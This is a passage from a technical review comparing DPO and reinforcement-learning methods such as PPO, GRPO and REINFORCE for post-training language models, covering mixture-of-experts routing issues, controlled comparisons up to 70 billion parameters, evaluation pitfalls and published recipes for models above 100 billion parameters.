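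Later systems deal with the longest answers in different ways. Some developers discard answers that take too long, but this biases training towards short ones. Others, including Meta, pause unfinished answers and continue them with the updated policy, which requires recomputing the cache and mixes the output of two policies in one answer. DORA, built by Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan, runs several versions of the policy side by side. Each version finishes the answers it began, while newer versions start on new prompts. A limit on the number of versions keeps answers from coming from policies that are too outdated.

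DORA made training up to 2.1 times as fast as training that waits for every answer, with no loss of quality on open benchmarks. In production, on a mixture-of-experts model with about 500 billion parameters, it made generation up to 6.2 times as fast. If generation had been taking 50% to 80% of each step, a 6.2-fold speedup would make the whole step about 1.7 to 3 times as fast.

### Mixture-of-experts models

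Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which complicate both DPO and reinforcement learning. In each layer, a small network called the router picks a few experts, or blocks of parameters, to process each token. Instella-MoE's router picks 6 of 64. A small change in the router's scores can send a token to different experts and abruptly change its probabilities.

When Liu and colleagues first applied DPO to Instella-MoE, the model became less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The researchers traced the problem to load balancing, which adjusts the router so that no expert gets too many tokens. Load balancing corrects the router's scores and adds a small term to the loss, and both methods were designed for the high learning rates of earlier stages. The learning rate for DPO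 was 1,250 times lower than for SFT, so load balancing kept moving the router while the preference data barely changed the rest of the network.

DPO changed the top-ranked expert from the one after SFT for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. The sets of six experts before and after DPO had about 3.5 experts in common with load balancing on and 5.8 with it off (overlap scores of 0.42 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1). With load balancing off, DPO improved answer quality without harming reasoning.

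DPO may be especially sensitive to such changes because its implicit reward compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. If a token goes through different experts in the two models, part of the difference in probability is unrelated to the preferences. The remedy is simple and adds no overhead, but the evidence for it comes from one model with 16 billion total parameters.

PPO and GRPO have a similar problem with the ratios of new to old token probabilities in their clipped objective. Zheng and colleagues, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, found that a single update to a model with 30 billion total parameters changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer. The token ratios then fluctuated so much that GRPO didn't train properly.

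The team's first solution was routing replay, which records the experts that the old policy used and makes the updated policy use the same ones when computing the ratios. This worked, but it took extra memory and communication, and may have kept the model from using its full capacity. Their newer algorithm, GSPO, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

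where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a change of experts doubles one token's probability and halves another's, the two cancel. If it only doubles one token's probability in a 2,000-token answer, $s$ rises by just 0.035%. The clipping limits have to be correspondingly tight, at 0.03% and 0.04% where GRPO's were 20% and 27%.

GSPO trained stably without routing replay and, at the same compute, learned faster than GRPO with routing replay. The Qwen team has used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. A follow-up, *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), also uses a ratio for the whole answer and gives less weight to tokens whose experts have changed too much.

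Reinforcement learning has a further complication that offline DPO avoids. Developers usually generate answers with one piece of software and train with another, and small numerical differences between the two can send the same token to different experts even before any update. For Instella-MoE's reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues recorded which experts were used in generation, reused those choices in training, and capped the remaining differences in probability.

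### What the saving buys

Going by the Tülu 3 experiment, a developer could do about 14 DPO runs with the compute needed for one PPO run, and could use the extra runs for tuning. When Lambert and colleagues tried six settings of length-normalized DPO on the same data, the average score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. At 70 billion parameters, changing only the learning rate moved the average by as much as 3.2 points. They could do little tuning at 405 billion parameters because each run took so much compute. A method that takes less compute, and that developers can therefore tune properly, may beat a better one that they have to run with guessed settings.

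Extra compute could also go toward training on more preference data, but compute alone doesn't provide that data. In Tülu 3, adding pairs with new prompts improved DPO's results, but recombining existing answers into six times as many pairs didn't raise the average score. Further passes over the same pairs risk over-optimization. Reinforcement learning can turn extra compute into better results more directly, at least on tasks with checkable answers, where Olmo 3 was still improving after 2,300 steps.

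The saving could also be used to generate fresh answers, though this is less reliable than the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues suggest. Lambert and colleagues continued training one of their DPO models with online DPO on mathematics problems, using a learned reward model to judge 200,000 episodes. Accuracy on GSM8K barely improved, and accuracy on MATH fell. Lambert and colleagues didn't pursue this for long, and a program that checks answers might have given better labels than the reward model.

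Generating fresh answers during training also removes DPO's advantage in memory and computation, since online DPO with a full-size reward model needs as much of both as GRPO. This is the version of DPO that has matched GRPO in a direct comparison. Iterative DPO is a compromise, since developers can generate all the answers for a round at once, without repeatedly transferring updated weights.

Meta reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO for its large models. That is a good reason to prefer DPO if the two methods give similar quality, but it doesn't show that they do. For a large company, the cost of one run may not decide the choice. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the 405-billion-parameter RLVR run in Tülu 3 cost about $35,000. Running it for 2,300 steps instead of 75 would cost about $1.1 million, and more with longer answers. A company that has already paid to pretrain a model of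 this size might spend that much for a small improvement, while a university group would have to choose DPO even if it were somewhat worse.

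## Controlled comparisons of DPO and PPO, up to 70 billion parameters

To test whether DPO produces worse models than PPO in exchange for using less compute, researchers train the same starting model with both methods on the same preference data. A fully matched comparison would also put equal effort into tuning each method. No published comparison is fully matched, and the mismatches can be large enough to affect which method performs better.

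### Summaries and conversations

The original DPO paper compared the two methods on two tasks. In the first, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to write positive film reviews, using an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. PPO's lower reward in that case must have come from poor optimization, since there was no learned reward model to be wrong.

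In the second task, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The paper also covered dialogue, but the only PPO model in that test was a public one that did no better than its base model.

Xu and colleagues got the opposite result with Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters and the 170,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's 42% of the time, lost 30% and tied 28%. On a separate reward model that neither method had used in training, the SFT model scored an average of 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, which uses a learned reward model to label new answers, scored 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

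They also trained the same model on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of safety and helpfulness. The preferred answer was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The table shows helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a general dataset | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
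| DPO, after more SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

The extra SFT helped DPO because it brought the model closer to the answers in the preference data. Removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe raised the share of safe answers to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its answers were still much less helpful.

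### Three settings that decide how well PPO does

PPO's results depend heavily on details that papers often mention only in passing. Xu and colleagues began with an ordinary implementation and a batch size of 64, then added three changes in turn:

1. **Advantage normalization.** They subtracted the mean from the advantages and divided by the standard deviation, so that the scale of the rewards no longer determined the size of the updates.
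2. **Larger batches.** Averaging over more answers makes each update less noisy.
3. **A moving reference model.** After each step, the reference model's parameters moved a little towards the policy's, $\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$, with $\alpha$ close to 1. The KL penalty then restrains sudden changes but doesn't tie the policy to its starting point.

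The table shows the effect on dialogue with the 7-billion-parameter model and on programming with Code Llama at 34 billion parameters. The programming problems come from APPS, a collection of competition-style exercises. The programming scores are the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
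|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The changes made little difference in dialogue, where ordinary PPO already beat DPO, but in programming they determined which method won. Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems and ordinary PPO solved 18.0%, so a team that tried only ordinary PPO would have reported a large win for DPO. A poor result for PPO is therefore weak evidence against the method unless the team tuned it carefully.

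### Programming with tests as the reward

Xu and colleagues ran the programming comparison at three model sizes. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other program. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests were used to label each one correct or incorrect. If all five failed, a correct program from the dataset served as the preferred answer.

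| Code Llama size | Level | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| | Interview | 7.8% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| | Competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 13 billion | Introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| | Interview | 8.7% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| | Competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 34 billion | Introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| | Interview | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
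| | Competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

DPO never improved on SFT here. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the 34-billion-parameter model could generate 1,000 programs per test problem and submit ten of them. It solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless. After iterative DPO, it solved 3.2%.

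A score of zero looks more like a broken training run than a measure of what DPO can do. Likelihood displacement is most likely when two responses share much of their text, as correct and incorrect programs do, and the DPO loss that Xu and colleagues give has no likelihood term to prevent it. In Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, DPO outperformed simple imitation only with that term.

The programming results are good evidence that carefully tuned PPO beats plain DPO with occasional new answers. They aren't evidence about learned rewards, because the tests supplied the reward for both methods.

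### The same pairs, skill by skill

Ivison and colleagues made the most careful comparison on ordinary preference data. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and used five datasets, each cut to at most about 61,000 pairs. For DPO, they trained the model directly on the pairs. For PPO, they used the same pairs to train a reward model the same size as the policy, and the policy generated new answers to the same prompts. They tested every model on 11 benchmarks.

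PPO had the higher overall average on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The mean lead was 0.7 points, which is small but statistically significant. The skills differed much more:

| Skill | PPO's average lead, in points | Datasets on which PPO led |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety | +2.3 | 2 of 5 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | 3 of 5 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 | 3 of 5 |
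| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | 1 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | 1 of 5 |

Coding is the only skill on which PPO consistently leads DPO, and over half of that lead arises because DPO made the model worse. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding. DPO lowered this on three of the five datasets, to as little as 39.0, while PPO raised it slightly on all five. PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where volunteers often preferred unsafe answers. Training on those data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO's main advantage in this experiment may therefore be that it does less harm to skills that are missing from the preference data or penalized by them.

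PPO also made the models more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which Ivison and colleagues suggest may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

The larger reward model raised PPO's overall average only slightly. A reward model that scores higher in tests can even produce a worse policy. When the team trained the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mixture of data, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 61.0% to 79.8%, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

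Changing PPO's unlabelled prompts helped when the new ones closely matched the test. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% after SFT to 62%. Adding general mathematics and coding prompts to the mix did not improve overall performance.

The team repeated the comparison with Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, using the earlier settings. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. One sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better method here, but PPO scored higher. With the mixed prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. Changing the prompts made a far bigger difference than changing the algorithm.

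Lambert and colleagues found no such lead for PPO when they chose an algorithm for Tülu 3. At 8 billion parameters, the SFT model averaged 55.7, the best PPO run 55.5 and ordinary DPO 55.2. PPO and ordinary DPO practically tied, but neither improved on the SFT model, so the tie is weak evidence of how they compare when training works. Length-normalized DPO reached 57.3, but that was the best of six settings, and PPO might also have scored higher with as much tuning.

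### A comparison at 70 billion parameters

The largest public experiment with both methods may be NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The team started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Three to five people judged most pairs of answers and recorded how much better the preferred one was, from "slightly better" to "much better". After discarding pairs on which the judges disagreed too much, the team had 6,766 pairs for training.

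They tried three forms of DPO: one with the ordinary loss, one that required a larger margin for stronger preferences, and one that multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. PPO used a reward model of the same size, trained on the same pairs.

They also tried REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no value network. The policy generates four answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. For example, if the rewards are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the best answer has an advantage of about 2.7 and the worst has about −2.7.

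All the benchmarks in the table use GPT-4 models as judges. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Ordinary DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO with margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
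| DPO weighted by strength | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Wang and colleagues found that no version of DPO beat either reinforcement-learning method on any measure, but PPO's lead is modest. The best DPO version tied with PPO on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, PPO led by 2.7 points, but each score has a standard error of about 1.7, so chance could easily account for the difference. Only PPO's 5.7-point lead on Arena-Hard looks unlikely to be due to chance.

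REINFORCE's lead over PPO is several times larger than PPO's lead over DPO. The team attributes REINFORCE's lead to PPO's value network, whose errors can bias the advantage estimates and destabilize training. If that is right, PPO isn't the strongest alternative to DPO at this size, so a tie with PPO wouldn't show that DPO matches the best reinforcement learning method.

The comparison isn't fully matched. The reward model was first trained on separate helpfulness ratings that DPO didn't use. PPO also had a wider hyperparameter search and two rounds of training, the second with a new reference model. PPO took 50 hours on an eight-GPU machine, compared with 16 for DPO and 64 for REINFORCE, not counting reward model training.

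Another test used only the older ratings, converted into pairs for DPO and used to train a different reward model for PPO. PPO led by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. Both methods now scored below the starting model on Arena-Hard, with 47.7 for DPO and 49.3 for PPO. The newer data added 5 to 9 points on Arena-Hard, about as large an effect as the choice between DPO and PPO.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, who found that offline DPO did far better than RLOO at 70 billion parameters. RLOO is essentially the same algorithm as this version of REINFORCE. The most likely explanation is the quality of the reward model. Sun and colleagues made no special effort to train a strong one, whereas the model used by Wang and colleagues ranked first on RewardBench at the time, with 94.1%. Reinforcement learning at this size can therefore do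 much better or much worse than DPO, depending on the reward model.

### Whether small experiments predict larger ones

Most comparisons use small models, and their rankings may not hold at larger sizes. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested this with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. Eight algorithms shared the same code, and the preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K problems. PPO wasn't among the eight. The most similar algorithm tested was a version of GRPO, which Li ran only at the two smallest sizes.

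| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of these methods on the smaller models but the best at 7 billion parameters, while SFT went from the best offline method at 1.5 billion to the worst at 7 billion. Li concludes that rankings on small models don't predict those on larger ones.

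Much of this reversal comes from how the answers were marked. The main scores count an answer as correct only if it has the expected format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% when the marking program searched the whole answer for the right number. With the more flexible marking, SimPO's accuracy at 7 billion parameters falls to 81.0% and DPO's rises to 85.0%, which puts DPO first and SimPO fourth of the five methods. SFT is still last, with 80.3%, so the reversal between SFT and DPO remains.

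SimPO's poor start may also reflect its settings. Like other losses that average over tokens, SimPO needs a much larger $\beta$ than DPO, but Li used 0.1 for both. With a target margin of 0.5, the preferred answer would reach the target only if its average log-probability per token were 5 higher than the rejected answer's, which corresponds to a probability about 150 times as high per token.

The 7-billion-parameter results also warrant caution because the study has a single author, relies mostly on one mathematics benchmark, and used LoRA at that size instead of training the full network. A test at 3 billion parameters showed little difference between the two methods, but nobody has repeated it at 7 billion.

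In a further experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. None was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. The best variant, ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT and drops the reference model, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. But with 19 variants, one could look better by chance, so Li used a strict significance threshold, which ORPO didn't meet. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so with only five runs, the test would often miss a real improvement of 5 points. The results undermine confident claims for any particular variant, but they don't show that all the variants are equally good.

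GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters. Its lead was 0.1 points on the harder MATH problems, which the models hadn't trained on, and 0.2 points on three tests of general reasoning. At least for small models, the gap between two algorithms can be large on the training task and nearly disappear on others.

### The results side by side

The table lists the comparisons by the size of the policy. Higher is better on every measure.

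| Policy size | Study | Measure | DPO | PPO or relative | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | Rafailov and colleagues | Sentiment reward at equal KL | Higher | Lower | PPO optimized poorly |
| 1.5 billion | Li | GSM8K | 49.1% | 58.0% (GRPO) | Stored pairs against new answers |
| 6 billion | Rafailov and colleagues | Wins against human summaries | 61% | 57% | Little tuning of DPO |
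| 7 billion | Xu and colleagues | Wins in direct comparison | 30% | 42% | Special effort on PPO |
| 7 billion | Xu and colleagues | APPS, introductory | 20.9% (iterative) | 29.4% | Special effort on PPO |
| 8 billion | Ivison and colleagues | Average of 11 benchmarks | 64.1 | 64.9 | Settings from another model |
| 8 billion | Lambert and colleagues | Average score | 55.2; 57.3 with length normalization | 55.5 | More settings for length-normalized DPO |
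| 13 billion | Ivison and colleagues | Average over five datasets | 57.7 | 58.4 | More compute for PPO |
| 13 billion | Xu and colleagues | APPS, introductory | 33.0% (iterative) | 36.4% | Special effort on PPO |
| 34 billion | Xu and colleagues | APPS, introductory | 34.2% (iterative) | 44.4% | Special effort on PPO |
| 70 billion | Wang and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 41.1 (best of three) | 43.8 | Extra ratings and tuning for PPO |
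| 70 billion | Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 52.9 (best of three) | 58.6 | Extra ratings and tuning for PPO |

PPO outperforms DPO in most of these comparisons, usually by a small margin outside programming. DPO's two clear wins are the oldest results.

### How the scores can mislead

Language models that act as judges tend to favour long answers. In the original DPO paper's direct comparison of summaries, people preferred DPO 58% to 42%. GPT-4 preferred DPO only 47% of the time when asked which summary was better, but 54% when the question also mentioned conciseness, so a small change to the judge's instructions reversed the winner.

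The same bias could have helped PPO at 70 billion parameters, because its answers were over 20% longer than DPO's. PPO's lead was larger on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, than on AlpacaEval, which does. Length can't fully explain REINFORCE's success, since REINFORCE also did far better on AlpacaEval. But its 29-point gain on Arena-Hard came with a slight drop on GSM8K, from 91.6% to 90.9%, and almost no change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a large gain in a judge's preferences needn't mean that the model has become more capable.

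Unequal tuning biases a comparison even when nobody intends it to. Suppose two methods are equally good and the scores of different settings vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 6 settings will then score about 1.3 points above average, and the best of 75 about 2.4 points above. Wang and colleagues searched 6 combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for each form of DPO, and 75 combinations for PPO that also included the batch size. PPO was more sensitive to its settings, which justified the wider search, but that search could by itself produce a lead of about a point. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose among saved versions of the models, so its scores are somewhat inflated for every method.

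It also isn't obvious what equal tuning would mean. If each method were tried with six hyperparameter configurations, PPO would use about three times as much compute as DPO, and a method with more hyperparameters needs more attempts to tune. A comparison at equal total compute would favour DPO more than any of these experiments do.

Random variation between training runs is just as easy to overlook. It comes from changes in the order of the data and the sampling of answers, and its size can't be measured from a single run. Li measured a standard deviation of 2.3 points for DPO, which implies that two runs of the same method would differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time. Averages over many benchmarks vary less than one mathematics score, and larger models may also vary less, but nobody has measured this at 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues' margins of error account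 for the limited number of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

Li found that a bug in the code fed the data in the same order whatever the random seed, so runs meant to be independent were identical. Fixing it lowered SimPO's accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The 7-billion-parameter runs were done before the fix, so the reported reversal effectively rests on one run per method.

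Ivison and colleagues' comparison across five datasets is the least exposed to this problem because they ran both methods again for each dataset. PPO did better every time, so its small average advantage at 13 billion parameters is the best-supported result here.

### Whether the gap changes with size

The data can't show whether the gap between DPO and PPO grows, shrinks or stays the same as models get larger. The studies also differ in their starting models, datasets, rewards and benchmarks, so comparing rows of the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

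Only Xu and colleagues ran both methods on one model family at three sizes. PPO's lead over iterative DPO on introductory problems was 8.5 points at 7 billion parameters, 3.4 at 13 billion and 10.2 at 34 billion. On competition problems it rose with size, from 1.1 to 1.8 to 5.4 points. PPO's gain over SFT also grew with size at every level of difficulty. This would fit the idea that a larger model finds more correct programs to learn from, but the rewards came from tests, not human preferences. The team's published tuning tests on programming used the two larger models, so the PPO settings may also have suited those better.

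AlpacaEval 2 is the closest thing to a common measure for preference data. PPO led DPO on it by an average of 3.4 points in the 13-billion-parameter experiments and by 2.7 points at 70 billion. These leads are similar, but the 70-billion figure alone is uncertain enough that PPO's lead could be growing or shrinking substantially with model size. Ivison and colleagues also found similar leads on the same preference dataset, 0.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.2 at 13 billion, though the two models came from different generations of Llama.

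Measuring how the difference between DPO and PPO changes with model size would require comparing them on one model family at three or more sizes, with the same preference data, separate tuning at each size and several runs of each method. Without such a study, a forecast for a 400-billion-parameter model would rest mainly on a single 70-billion-parameter experiment, in which replacing PPO with REINFORCE made a larger difference than replacing DPO with PPO.

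## What is known from models above 100 billion parameters

Several developers have published training recipes for models with more than 100 billion parameters, and many of these recipes include DPO. They leave little doubt that DPO can improve a model of this size. It is much less clear whether PPO would have improved it more, because teams usually report scores only for the methods they kept. Ouyang and colleagues couldn't compare the two either, because they trained their 175-billion-parameter PPO policy before DPO existed.

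### Llama 3 405B and Meta's claim about PPO

Meta tried both methods while developing Llama 3 and chose DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for its largest version, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Each round went roughly like this:

1. People compared answers from two different models and recorded how strongly they preferred one. They could also edit the better answer to improve it further.
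2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far.
3. The best available model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and on other, mostly synthetic, examples.
5. DPO then trained the resulting SFT model, mainly on the latest comparisons. Meta discarded pairs in which the preference was only slight.

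At each stage, Meta also averaged the parameters of models from several runs.

This was iterative DPO with human judges. The reward model filtered the SFT data but was not used in the DPO loss. Because DPO mostly used the latest comparisons, the answers it trained on stayed fairly close to what the current policy would write. The recipe saved compute but still needed a new batch of human judgements every round.

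Meta added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss and excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so including them pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspects that this conflict is why models trained with these tokens in the loss sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

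According to the paper, DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on tests like IFEval, which measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. This is the most direct statement about the two methods in the reports discussed here, but the section has no comparison table. It also doesn't specify how large the PPO models were, which reward model they used or how much tuning they received. These details matter because, in programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO beat ordinary PPO but lost to carefully tuned PPO.

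Meta had experience with PPO, so a beginner's mistake seems unlikely. Lambert and Timbers describe how it trained Llama 2 in several rounds that each combined PPO with picking the best of several answers. However, Meta also wanted to keep Llama 3's training simple, and the Llama 3 paper describes reinforcement-learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale. Meta might therefore have chosen PPO only if it performed clearly better.

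The claim also applies to a particular mix of tasks, since about 82% of Meta's comparisons came from general English prompts and only 6% from reasoning and tool use. DPO could have been the better choice for that mix but the worse one for mathematics or programming tasks where answers can be checked reliably.

Two other findings in the paper suggest that results from small models may not predict results at 405 billion parameters. Adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets at the end of pretraining raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% and 6.4%, but made almost no difference to the largest model. Training on programs written by a larger model also considerably improved the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own programs didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta ran the programs and used the errors as feedback.

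The second finding affects where preference pairs can come from, although neither finding is about DPO. Recipes for small models often take the preferred answers from a stronger model. A company training its strongest model has no stronger one to use, so it must find better answers by sampling and judging them.

### Nemotron-4 340B

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives scores after each training stage, so we can see how much DPO added. NVIDIA trained the dense 340B model with SFT, then DPO, then three rounds of reward-aware preference optimization.

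Language models generated over 98% of the data for these stages. When a prompt had a known solution or a program could check the response, NVIDIA used that solution or program to decide which response was better. For other prompts, it first used a language model as the judge and later its own 340-billion-parameter reward model. On the difficult chat pairs in RewardBench, the reward model picked the better response 87% of the time and the language model 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

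| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reward-aware, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

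DPO changed these scores very little, while the first reward-aware round raised IFEval by 16.5 points. The two stages differed in more than the loss, so this doesn't show that plain DPO fails at this size. The DPO stage used 160,000 pairs, with strict filtering of the preferred answers. The reward-aware stage used 300,000 pairs with looser filtering, a smaller likelihood term and a wider search over $\beta$. Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, later found no advantage for the reward-aware loss over well-tuned DPO at 70 billion parameters. New data and better settings may therefore explain much of the jump.

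NVIDIA also saw likelihood displacement. Preferred and rejected answers both lost probability as training went on, even when the preferred ones were good, and an improvement on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. According to the report, the pairs didn't come from the reference model, which is one possible reason.

The choice of $\beta$ may be another cause. NVIDIA searched values between 0.0003 and 0.003, far below the usual 0.1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.001 and the gap between the two log-ratios has grown to 100. The margin is then only 0.1, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.475. DPO normally gives less weight to pairs that it already ranks correctly, but with such a small $\beta$ it hardly reduces their weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a similar loss without this weighting could ruin a model. This explanation is a guess, because the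 report doesn't give the $\beta$ NVIDIA chose or how much the weights changed.

NVIDIA also chose DPO even though it had a strong reward model at this size. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench when the report came out, but NVIDIA used it to filter and label data instead of training against it with PPO. In experiments by Wang and colleagues a few months later, REINFORCE far outperformed DPO at 70 billion parameters, so labelling preference pairs may not have been the best use of the reward model.

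### Tülu 3 at three sizes

Tülu 3 used nearly the same recipe for models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Ai2's model page *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B-DPO* lists scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The RLVR stage used PPO with a program that checks answers. The AlpacaEval scores are again corrected for answer length.

| Measure | Parameters | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 billion | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
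| | 70 billion | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| | 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| MATH | 8 billion | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | 70 billion | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| | 405 billion | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 8 billion | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| | 70 billion | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| | 405 billion | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| | 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
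| | 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO's average gain falls from 4.0 points to 3.3 and then 2.1 as the model grows. These averages cover twelve benchmarks for the two smaller models but ten for the largest, some of them with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. On the ten benchmarks that all three models share, DPO's average gains are 3.8, 3.1 and 2.2 points, so the missing benchmarks don't explain the decline. The different prompts might explain some of it.

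DPO's average gain on the ten shared benchmarks shrank by 1.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, and MATH accounts for about 1.4 of those points. DPO raised the MATH score by 10.5 points at 8 billion parameters and by 8.6 at 70 billion, but lowered it by 3.5 at 405 billion.

Chat quality shows no such decline. DPO added about 20 points at every size on AlpacaEval, which uses an automatic judge to compare answers. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, AlpacaEval accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The other nine benchmarks improved by only 0.3 points on average, so DPO did little for the model's other skills. Safety scores fell at all three sizes.

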